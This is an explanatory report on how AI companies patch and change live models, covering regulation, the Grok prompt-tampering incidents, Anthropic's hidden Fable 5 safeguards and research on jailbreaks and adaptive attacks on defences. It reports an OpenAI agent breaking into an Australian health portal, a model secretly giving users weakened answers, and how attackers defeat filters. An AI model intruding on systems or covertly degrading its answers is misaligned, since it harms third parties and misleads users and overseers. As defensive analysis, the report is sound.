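X's editing block applied to everyone, but X promised to stop users from generating new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing only in places where doing so is illegal. These include the United Kingdom, according to TechSpot.

A switch of this kind usually infers the user's country from their internet address, which can give the wrong country. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, 5% of them from a country with a strict rule, and it misjudges whether a user is in that country 1% of the time. Each day the service fails to apply the rule to 5,000 requests from inside the country and wrongly applies it to 95,000 from outside. Most of those 95,000 do not concern the forbidden subject, so their senders notice no difference. The 5,000 is an underestimate, because anyone who wants to avoid the rule can use a virtual private network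 (VPN) to appear to be abroad.

A block based on users' location can work as designed and still fail to protect the people it is meant for. Blocking British users doesn't help a British woman if the person making an image of her lives in a country without such a law. When the harm is to a person in a picture, the victim's location matters more than the user's, but the service seldom knows where the victim is. The export-control order on Fable 5 had a similar fault, since it sorted users by nationality.

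The EU AI Act also applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, 2026). A company based elsewhere can either apply the strictest rule everywhere, which blocks some lawful work, or maintain several regional versions and test each one. If it can't tell where a request comes from, the strict version is the safer default for serious harms.

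### China's rules on humanlike chatbots

Chinese companies responded to a new law by removing a feature. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the law, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives its publication date as April 10 and its effective date as July 15. The law covers public services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins note that it is much narrower than China's general rules on generative AI.

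ByteDance announced that, from July 15, people would no longer be able to build their own AI characters on Doubao, which has over 300 million monthly users. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* gives July 10 as the shutdown date for the humanlike agents on Alibaba's Qwen and July 15 for further agent features. Tencent's Yuanbao had made the same change in June.

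A filter could have enforced part of the new law, but many of the duties concern other parts of the service.

| Duty | What the company has to change |
|---|---|
| Produce no content that encourages suicide or self-harm | A filter on the chatbot's answers |
| Give users an easy way to leave | The interface |
| Warn about excessive use and step in when a user seems addicted | Monitoring across many conversations |
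| Don't train on sensitive conversations | The data used for future models |
| Complete safety assessments and filings, which app stores must check | Paperwork and internal review |

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, the rule on self-harm comes from Article 8 and the easy exit from Article 19. The monitoring duty is probably the most difficult for software, because a single message from a dependent user may be ordinary, and a filter that reads messages one by one would pass it.

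ByteDance stayed in the AI companion business. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that Doubao's notice pointed users to a separate companion app. ByteDance may have found it easier to meet all the duties in one specialised product than in a general chatbot.

The law may not be the only reason for the shutdowns. In *Are we human?*, Chen (2026) links them to the new rules, and the timing strongly supports that. But in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, Ma and Zhang (2026) report that Doubao gave "product adjustment" as the reason. An analyst they interviewed thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a feature that made little money.

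Removing the feature stops people from using it, but doesn't show that they became less dependent on chatbots. Some will have followed the link to the companion app. Others can describe a character in an ordinary message, since people had built many of the old agents with only a few lines of text. The change is also only partly reversible. Users could export their conversations for a while, but Doubao planned to delete the data permanently on October 15. After that, the company could switch the feature back on but couldn't restore the companions people had spent months with.

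### The EU ban on its first day

The EU regulation entered into force on July 27, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026), and the ban on intimate images began to apply on December 2. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps.

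That day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. One day is too short to judge a law, but the figure suggests a weakness that better filters won't fix, because the operators of these sites sell what the law forbids and don't want to block it. Enforcement depends on regulators, app stores and payment companies. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed the regulators they should have named 15 months earlier.

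Companies that do want to comply also lack a final interpretation. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, so a company may soon have to revise a rule it wrote for December 2.

### When a change creates new legal duties

Some laws regulate changes to AI systems. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. These duties don't apply yet, but the definition already matters to companies planning updates to such systems.

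The definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on whether the change alters the model's weights or can be switched off. A filter that removes insults from a recruitment tool's messages would probably not be substantial, but a steering vector that makes the tool more cautious could be if it also makes the rankings less accurate for some applicants. A business that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system can also take over the provider's legal duties.

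A different test applies to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a business that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adding a system prompt requires no training, and training a typical adapter uses far less than a third of that computing power.

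The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) focuses on risk instead of computing power. Developers of the most advanced models write a report explaining why the model's serious risks are acceptable. They must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as new tools or further training that makes the model more capable. If the cause is a deliberate change, they must finish the update before releasing the change. An emergency filter would rarely require an update, because it reduces risk. Removing the filter later might require one if the original explanation relied on it.

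California and New York have also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Source of the duty | Event | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
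| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | A safety incident covered by the act | 72 hours |

A company that fixes a weakness within an hour still has to report a qualifying incident, and it needs to have saved the evidence before changing the system. Most jailbreaks don't qualify. California's definition mainly covers actual catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries that result when someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, as Anthropic describes it, would probably not have met that definition.

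### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can review changes to a device before they are needed. In 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the agency published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. Once the FDA approves a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure.

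Under the guidance, the manufacturer should describe each planned modification, explain how it will develop, test and release the modification, and assess the benefits and risks. Suppose a program looks for tumours in chest scans, and the manufacturer expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan might allow it to adjust the detection threshold for each scanner, but only if the program still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. Using the program to diagnose a different disease would need a new application.

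The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change isn't a substantial modification if the company planned it in advance and the original assessment covered it.

This approach would suit some emergency measures for chatbots. Even without knowing what the next jailbreak will be, a company can describe its possible responses in a plan, such as raising a classifier's threshold within a set range, sending a category of requests to an older model, or turning off file uploads. A regulator could review their likely effects on users beforehand and let the company use them immediately when needed. Advance approval would be much less useful for a newly trained classifier or steering vector, because the company can't measure its side effects until it exists.

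### Duties that no filter can meet

A filter can stop a model from reciting a copyrighted book, but it can't change what the developer copied to train the model. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, adopt a policy on copyright, and keep technical documentation up to date. Adding a filter doesn't help the developer meet the first two duties and may create more work under the third, because the documentation has to match the system.

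Under the EU ban, a service designed for intimate images also needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A classifier can't verify a user's claim that the person agreed.

China's ban on training with sensitive conversations applies to a step that comes before any output filter. If a company has already trained a model on such conversations, a filter may keep the model from repeating them, but the weights still reflect them. Complying could then mean retraining the model without the data or withdrawing it.

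## Who may change a live model, and who is told

Most changes to a live model fall well below the thresholds for legally required reporting, so companies mostly decide for themselves who may make a change and whom to tell. The tools that let staff block a jailbreak in minutes also let one employee change the political views a chatbot expresses, or let managers weaken a model's answers without telling paying customers. Elon Musk's company xAI had the first problem with Grok in 2025, and Anthropic caused the second with Fable 5 in June 2026.

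### Three faults in Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's public system prompt instructing the chatbot to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said that Musk was not involved and that the company reverted the edit as soon as people pointed it out.

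Babuschkin also said that the system was working as it should. Openness did help, since outsiders found the line by reading the prompt. But the line was already live by then, and it would have been better to catch it in a review before release.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, which directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The fault lasted a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI didn't say who made the change, how they got that access, or why nobody noticed at first.

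xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees editing the prompt without a review, and a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI already had a review process, but whoever made the edit got round it.

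The next fault had a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some code that fed into the Grok bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok produced antisemitic replies, and the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

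The checks xAI promised in May were aimed at staff who edit prompts. According to xAI, nobody meant to edit the prompt in July, so a rule about prompt edits might not have applied. If the round-the-clock team was already working, it was slow to stop a very visible fault.

xAI blamed the July fault partly on a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, but Willison couldn't find that line in xAI's published prompt history. He judged the company's manual publishing process inadequate and recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Even then, the public copy may not show everything, because xAI publishes its prompts as templates, and other software can fill in parts of the text at run time.

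### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5, on June 9, 2026, said classifiers would send requests on three subjects to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the post left out a fourth subject, frontier AI development, which appeared only in the 319-page system card. If someone wanted help with work such as building the infrastructure to train a large model or designing AI chips, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively than it could, and the user would not be told.

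The card listed prompt modification, steering vectors and small fine-tuned components only as examples, and no public source shows which of them Anthropic used. The revised card confirms only that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It also reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic investigated as possible distress in the model, and that the launched version caused no increase in apparent distress.

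Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3,000 requests a day on a service that handles 10 million. It expected these to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the low average hides a much larger effect on a few customers. Suppose all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average amount of traffic. The share of their requests that got weaker help would be

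$$\frac{0.03\%}{0.1\%} = 30\%$$

AI developers probably send more requests than most customers, which would lower this share, but it could still cover much of the work they wanted the model for.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction itself. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service also prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and a technical limit would work even on people willing to break those terms. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its own best model for frontier research, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Howard and also Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who said the policy strengthened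 the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the backlash, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust, and that it could target a hidden one more narrowly and launch it sooner, with very few false positives.

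This is a reasonable engineering argument. Attackers who can see every block learn where a filter's boundary lies, and the developer may have to block more harmless requests to keep them away from it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AISI that improves an attack step by step, using only whether the classifier flagged each attempt. A slightly worse answer gives such a search much less information. But the essay asks why, if silence works so well, Anthropic didn't use it for cybersecurity and biology, where a jailbreak could do more harm.

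Nobody outside Anthropic could check its promise of few false positives, either. Complaints from users who saw wrongful blocks had helped the company improve earlier filters, but users who get a secretly weakened answer may blame the model or their own question instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a related worry that academic researchers testing Fable 5's ability might unknowingly measure the restriction. People also worried about paying for answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

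The doubt affected far more than the 0.03% of requests. Safety researchers often train and examine models themselves, and several told the essay's writer that they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether their research would trigger the safeguards. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, as it did for other subjects.

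Anthropic adopted roughly that solution late on Wednesday, June 10, the day after the launch, and published the revised card on June 11. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would get the same visible fallback as requests on the other three subjects. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* notes that the company kept the restriction. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

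A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported that a request was moved to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. This looks like a false positive, since checking a paper is very different from building a frontier model. The reader added that the work was so good that they knew about the switch only from the notice. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that a hidden downgrade would be hard to detect, even for someone who understood the subject.

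### Inference integrity

Anthropic trains Claude towards a published document called Claude's Constitution, which says the model should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the hidden safeguards plausibly made the deployed system do the opposite. Users would have got secretly weakened answers even if training had worked perfectly. A company that makes promises about training therefore also needs to promise that it won't secretly alter the model's behaviour while it runs, which Forethought calls inference integrity.

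A run-time change is also easier to hide than a new training goal. A company could apply it to one political party's supporters, or to one person, and remove it the next day. Forethought adds that once a company has these tools, a government could pressure it to use them, as governments have pressured social networks to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

Outside testing offers limited protection. If a change affects 0.03% of requests at random, the rule of three implies that testers would need

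$$n \approx \frac{3}{0.0003} = 10{,}000$$

requests for a 95% chance of meeting it even once. They would then have to recognise that the answer was worse than it should have been. Testers who know which subject to try could manage with far fewer requests, but if the change applies only to certain accounts, no number of requests from other accounts will reveal it.

The argument is a convincing case against relying on training documents alone. Those documents still matter, because training shapes every answer that no added component alters. Anthropic estimated that such answers made up over 99.9% of Fable 5's traffic. Forethought also gives no example of a company making the wholly undisclosed political changes it warns about. Anthropic disclosed its policy, although in a place where few customers would look.

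Forethought wants companies to pledge to prominently disclose any intervention that degrades or alters answers under certain conditions. Employees could then treat a breach as grounds for whistleblowing. Forethought also suggests a "system spec", which would apply the standards in a document like Claude's Constitution to the whole deployed system. Outside verification would come later, so at first the public would have to trust the company's word, as it does with training documents.

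Such a pledge would be difficult to word, because a ban on every unannounced difference between users would make ordinary A/B tests much harder. A better pledge might allow short tests on randomly chosen users if the company gives general notice that it runs them. It might also prohibit the company from singling out people or topics for worse answers without telling those affected.

### How much can a company safely announce?

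Publishing every detail of a safeguard would help attackers. Someone who knows which text a signature matches can reword a prompt to avoid it, and someone with a copy of a classifier can test prompts against it in private. A full description of an emergency patch could also reveal the jailbreak before the fix has reached every server.

A possible compromise is to announce a change but keep its details secret. Fable 5's original system card did almost this, disclosing the safeguards' subject, the rough share of traffic affected and some possible methods, but not which requests were affected. This protected the detector, but people whose work came close to what the safeguards covered had to guess whether a poor answer was deliberate.

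The replacement works better because Anthropic also notifies the affected person at the time of the request. The company can still keep the classifier's threshold and training data private. A public notice of what a safeguard covers and a notice on each affected request give users most of what they need, without giving attackers enough information to copy the filter.

An attacker can learn from the notice whether each attempt was flagged. If the system blocks the request, the refusal usually reveals this anyway, so the notice adds little. If the system only weakens the answer, the notice removes most of the protection that silence provided. The developer may then need a wider safety margin, which would block or weaken more harmless requests. But users who are told can at least take their work elsewhere, which is a good reason to prefer giving notice.

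Companies can be much more open about system prompts. An instruction about tone or political sources is little help to an attacker, and users have an obvious interest in seeing it. A line that describes a new jailbreak could help attackers, so the company could withhold it until the fix is complete. But The Decoder points out that Grok's training data and alignment methods remain opaque even though xAI publishes its prompts, so even a complete prompt explains only part of a chatbot's behaviour.

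When a company withholds a configuration, it can still make a record that it can't secretly rewrite later. On the day of the change, it publishes

$$c = H(m \,\|\, r)$$

Here $m$ is the complete configuration, $r$ is a long random number, and the bars mean that the two are joined. $H$ is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Finding a different file that gives the same string is practically impossible, and the random number stops outsiders from identifying the configuration by testing guesses. When secrecy is no longer needed, the company releases $m$ and $r$, and anyone can recalculate $c$.

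This shows that the company had written that exact configuration by that date. It doesn't show that the servers used it, or that the company had no second configuration for selected customers. An auditor would have to inspect the servers to establish either.

### Controls that would have helped

The four incidents had different causes, so no single control would have prevented them all.

| Incident | Most useful control | Reason |
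|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Approval by a second person | xAI attributed the edit to one employee |
| Grok, May 2025 | Signatures that the servers check | The editor got round the existing review |
| Grok, July 2025 | Review of the fully assembled prompt, and removal of old instructions | A code update brought the instructions back |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Notice to affected users | The company itself had adopted the policy |

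Two-person approval works best when the servers enforce it. An employee proposes a change, and software assembles the entire configuration, including the exact instructions the model will receive. A second employee compares it with the current version. If both approve, each signs the configuration's hash with a private key. The servers refuse to load any configuration without two valid signatures.

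If servers run only files that two employees have signed, no server will run a file from an employee who skips the review. The control can still fail if the two employees collude, or if someone can change the code that checks the signatures, so that code needs the same protection. A reviewer can also approve a bad change without reading it properly, so staff should run the behaviour tests before anyone signs.

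Emergencies need a faster process, since the second approver may be asleep when a jailbreak spreads. One person on duty could take emergency measures the company has already planned alone, as long as someone else reviews the decision within a few hours. Removing a safeguard or changing what the model tells people about politics should always need approval from two people, because neither is likely to be as urgent.

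Emergency patches tend to stay in place after the emergency ends, so each one should have an owner and an expiry date, perhaps two weeks after its release. When a patch against a dangerous jailbreak reaches that date, its owner should replay the attack and then renew, replace or remove the patch. The patch shouldn't switch off automatically, because the attack may still work. When staff retire a set of instructions, they should also remove it from the live code, so that a later update can't bring it back as one did at xAI.

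A change log records who proposed and approved each change, when it reached users, why the company made it, which tests it passed, and whom the company told. Staff should be able to add entries but not alter old ones. When complaints arrive, staff can compare the dates of the complaints with the log, which would help in a case like Claude Code's, where three changes overlapped. An outside auditor can also compare the log with what is running on the servers. The auditor matters most for a change like Fable 5's, because managers who want a hidden restriction can supply both signatures.

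Business customers need more notice than ordinary users because a change can break their own products. For a planned change, the developer should give them time to test the old and new versions side by side. In an emergency, it can tell them the same day, without describing the attack, which kinds of request the change affects, what their software will now receive in response, and where to report false positives.

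The notice should also cover what happens to customers' data. Fable 5's new classifiers require Anthropic to store prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a policy violation. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the model for this reason, although it used other Claude models under an arrangement that stores no data. A law firm or hospital might have to stop using a model the same day if an emergency filter introduced a similar requirement.

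## What a fast patch cannot fix

A company with good controls and a practised emergency process can get a patch to its users within hours. By then, the attack may already have worked for days, because the exposure window opens with the first misuse, which may happen well before anyone reports it.

### Counting the misuse

If people misuse a weakness $r$ times a day, the number of successful misuses is

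$$M = r\,(T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{build}} + T_{\text{release}})$$

A jailbreak can be misused until the company detects the misuse, builds and tests a fix, and releases it. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 200 times a day, and the company needs 3 days to detect it, 1 to build and test the fix, and 2 to release it. Over those 6 days, 1,200 misuses occur.

| What the company improves | Window | Successful misuses | Prevented |
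|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 days | 1,200 | 0 |
| Builds the fix in half the time | 5.5 days | 1,100 | 100 |
| Releases it in half the time | 5 days | 1,000 | 200 |
| Detects the misuse in half the time | 4.5 days | 900 | 300 |
| Blocks the whole subject as soon as it detects the misuse | 3 days | 600 | 600 |

Saving a day at any stage prevents 200 misuses. Halving the detection time helps more here than halving any other stage because detection takes longest. Most research on fast patching, such as work on generating training data from one observed jailbreak, shortens only the building stage. The emergency block in the last row prevents more misuses than any other improvement, but it also blocks ordinary users until a narrower fix is ready.

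The steady rate is a simplification, because people share jailbreaks that work. If there were 19 misuses on the first day and the number doubled daily, the six-day total would be about the same, 1,197. But 608 of those would happen on the last day, so blocking the jailbreak one day earlier would prevent about half the total.

### An 84-day delay in Australia

Detection can take far longer than three days. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

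| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff found the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |

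The case shows how long a serious incident can go unnoticed inside a leading developer. OpenAI found this one only by going back over billions of training and evaluation runs. The case doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would notice a jailbreak in ChatGPT, because the agent was not a public product. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in "internal training and evaluation", and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

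The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already had a record of the breach. The vulnerability was in the agency's server, so OpenAI could not fix it by changing its model. Until the agency knew, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. OpenAI then sent its warning to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

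A faster method of building patches would have made no difference when an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health portal, because neither the agent's owner nor the website's owner noticed the intrusion when it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay in notifying the government and said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

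### When one answer is enough

Peng and colleagues, who proposed rapid response, expect it to work best when each failure does little harm, because the developer then has time to fix the weakness before the harm adds up. They think it may be inadequate on its own when a single answer could do great damage. Rapid response is therefore likely to help more against an attacker who needs the jailbroken model for weeks than against one who needs it for only a few exchanges.

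The argument for rapid response is strong when misuse depends on repeated access to a jailbreak. For example, a gang might want to use a jailbroken chatbot to write to fraud victims every day for a month. If the company closes the jailbreak after 6 days, the gang loses 80% of the planned work unless it finds another way in.

It doesn't hold up for something like instructions for making a pathogen. The first person to get them can save them, and the patch stops only people who ask later. Suppose one in 10,000 successful misuses leads to a catastrophe. With the 1,200 misuses in the earlier example, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

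$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1200} \approx 11\%$$

Halving the detection time reduces the number of misuses to 900 and the chance of catastrophe to about 9%. The relative improvement is about a quarter, the same as for the number of fraudulent messages, but a 9% chance of catastrophe would still be unacceptable.

The severity of a harm doesn't determine how quickly an attacker can cause it. A weapons project might take months and raise new questions whenever a step fails in the laboratory, so a patch could interrupt even a potentially catastrophic project. An attacker who expects to lose access can ask every foreseeable question in one afternoon, but can't ask about problems that haven't come up yet. By contrast, some fairly ordinary misuse leaves a lasting product, such as malware that keeps running after the company blocks the jailbreak used to write it.

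Agents make quick harm more likely because they can complete many steps without waiting for a person. The agent in the Medicare case broke into the portal around 4 to 5 a.m. An attack that once took weeks of questions and answers might now take one night, well within a six-day exposure window.

Peng and colleagues also consider whether a developer might get an early warning. People may try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before anyone uses it for a dangerous request. Most people who discover jailbreaks may also mean no harm but use methods similar to those of attackers. Early warning is plausible for techniques that spread through public forums, but it gives no protection against someone who finds a technique alone, tells nobody and first uses it for a dangerous request.

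When a single answer is enough to cause harm, the main protection therefore has to be in place before release. A company can set a wide safety margin, restrict access to approved users, or withhold the model. OpenAI withheld a version of Astra that failed its safety evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

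A patch may stop working soon after release, because attackers can study it and adapt. Most published tests miss this because they use a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

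Some of the defences protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system will read. The table gives results for nine of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Changes to the prompt that keep the model on the user's task | Above 95% |
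| RPO | A protective prompt that software has optimised against known attacks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against harmful answers | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate filters | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |

Stored attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences. Two other results affect how to read the experiments on changes inside the model. Circuit Breakers completely stopped the past-tense jailbreak on one Llama model in Park and colleagues' comparison, but it stopped nothing once attackers adapted to it. RPO, like Arif and colleagues' soft prompt, uses an optimisation procedure to find the protective text. That soft prompt also blocked every jailbreak in its test, but nobody has shown that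 it would do better than RPO against an attacker who knew about it.

Human attackers succeeded even more often than automated ones. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively beat every defence they faced. In a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants succeeded every time. A company that tests its patches only with automated attacks will therefore probably overestimate how well the patches work.

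These conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power. In the automated tests of filters, they could also see the filter's confidence score, which a company has no reason to reveal. A live service can close an account after repeated failures. Most of the filters were small classifiers, so the results don't show how often attacks would succeed against a larger system like Anthropic's. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters a "useful—but limited" layer of defence because filters stop unsophisticated attackers, but adding more of them did not solve the problem. Many successful attacks looked so ordinary that a filter could have caught them only by blocking many more harmless requests.

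The better-protected commercial models of 2026 resisted for longer, but specialists still jailbroke them. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) says that jailbreaks carry over to many systems because they work through ordinary language. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that jailbreaks are "not isolated implementation flaws" but a persistent weakness of systems that take instructions as text.

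A very high block rate on known attacks is weak evidence that a patch will stop the next one. This applies to the 99.6% reduction in the rapid response experiment and to the 99% block rate for Amazon's bypass of Fable 5. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a company updates its filters may design attacks around the update process.

### The ability behind the filter

Programmers fix an ordinary software flaw by changing the faulty code, and attacks that depended on the flaw stop working. A jailbreak patch usually leaves the model able to write the exploit or explain the chemistry, and only makes one route to that answer harder to use. Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

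Some jailbreaks depend on abilities that users want. A model that reads many languages and codes can also read a harmful request in any of them. Removing that ability would make the model worse at translation and programming. Under Anthropic's severity scale, staff can raise the rating of a jailbreak that exploits such a fundamental ability, because it will take a long time to fix.

Developers cannot safely count on the disguise needed to get past a filter to also spoil the answer. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, it degraded Claude Opus 4's answers to some extent. But a newer paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), bases the conclusion in its title on tests of 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The two results come from different jailbreaks and possibly different models.

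The best reply is that a safeguard can be worth having even if someone can eventually beat it. Anthropic thinks making any model fully robust is probably impossible, and aims to make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort". There is good evidence that the cost of a jailbreak can rise a lot. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak from published techniques cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 for Fable 5. Most casual attackers would give up long before spending that much.

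Fast patching raises an attacker's costs further by shortening the time each jailbreak works. Suppose a jailbreak costs $15,000 to find. If it works for 60 days, access costs $250 a day. If the company blocks it after 6 days, access costs $2,500 a day, and the attacker then has to pay to find another. Patching matters even more after someone publishes a jailbreak, because everyone else can then use it for almost nothing.

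The reply has limits, because a government or large criminal group can easily spend $15,000, and one successful jailbreak is enough if the harm needs only one answer. An attacker can also switch to a less protected model that is good enough for the task. In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models could also find the flaws in Amazon's report, so making Fable 5 harder to jailbreak did little to stop attackers from getting that particular help.

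### How long a known jailbreak keeps working

The cost calculation depends on how long a jailbreak lasts, and there is little evidence about that. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurement in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated between February and December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked, so the researchers could use old copies of the site to estimate which were popular on each day.

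A filter trained on the first month's data and left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The miss rate rose because people had moved on to new attacks, not because the filter had got worse at recognising the old ones.

Weekly retraining largely solved this problem. The researchers had the filter label each new prompt as harmful or harmless, then trained it on those labels. This cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with the filter set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts. Using the filter's own labels worked as well as having people label all the earlier prompts each week, because most new jailbreaks in the data resembled older ones.

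A filter retrained on its own labels can't learn to recognise a kind of attack it has never flagged. Piet and colleagues therefore added a monitor that checks whether the suspicious part of a prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful questions. The monitor missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, which was worse overall than the retrained filter, but it found some new kinds of attack that the filter had missed. Because of the monitor's higher false positive rate, the researchers think it might not be suitable for retraining filters automatically, and they suggest using it to alert human analysts to possible new threats.

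The study assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter or adapt to it, and it covered only single prompts written by hand. Its data is also three years old. The study measured how quickly new jailbreaks make a filter outdated, not how long a known jailbreak keeps working on a live product after someone reports it.

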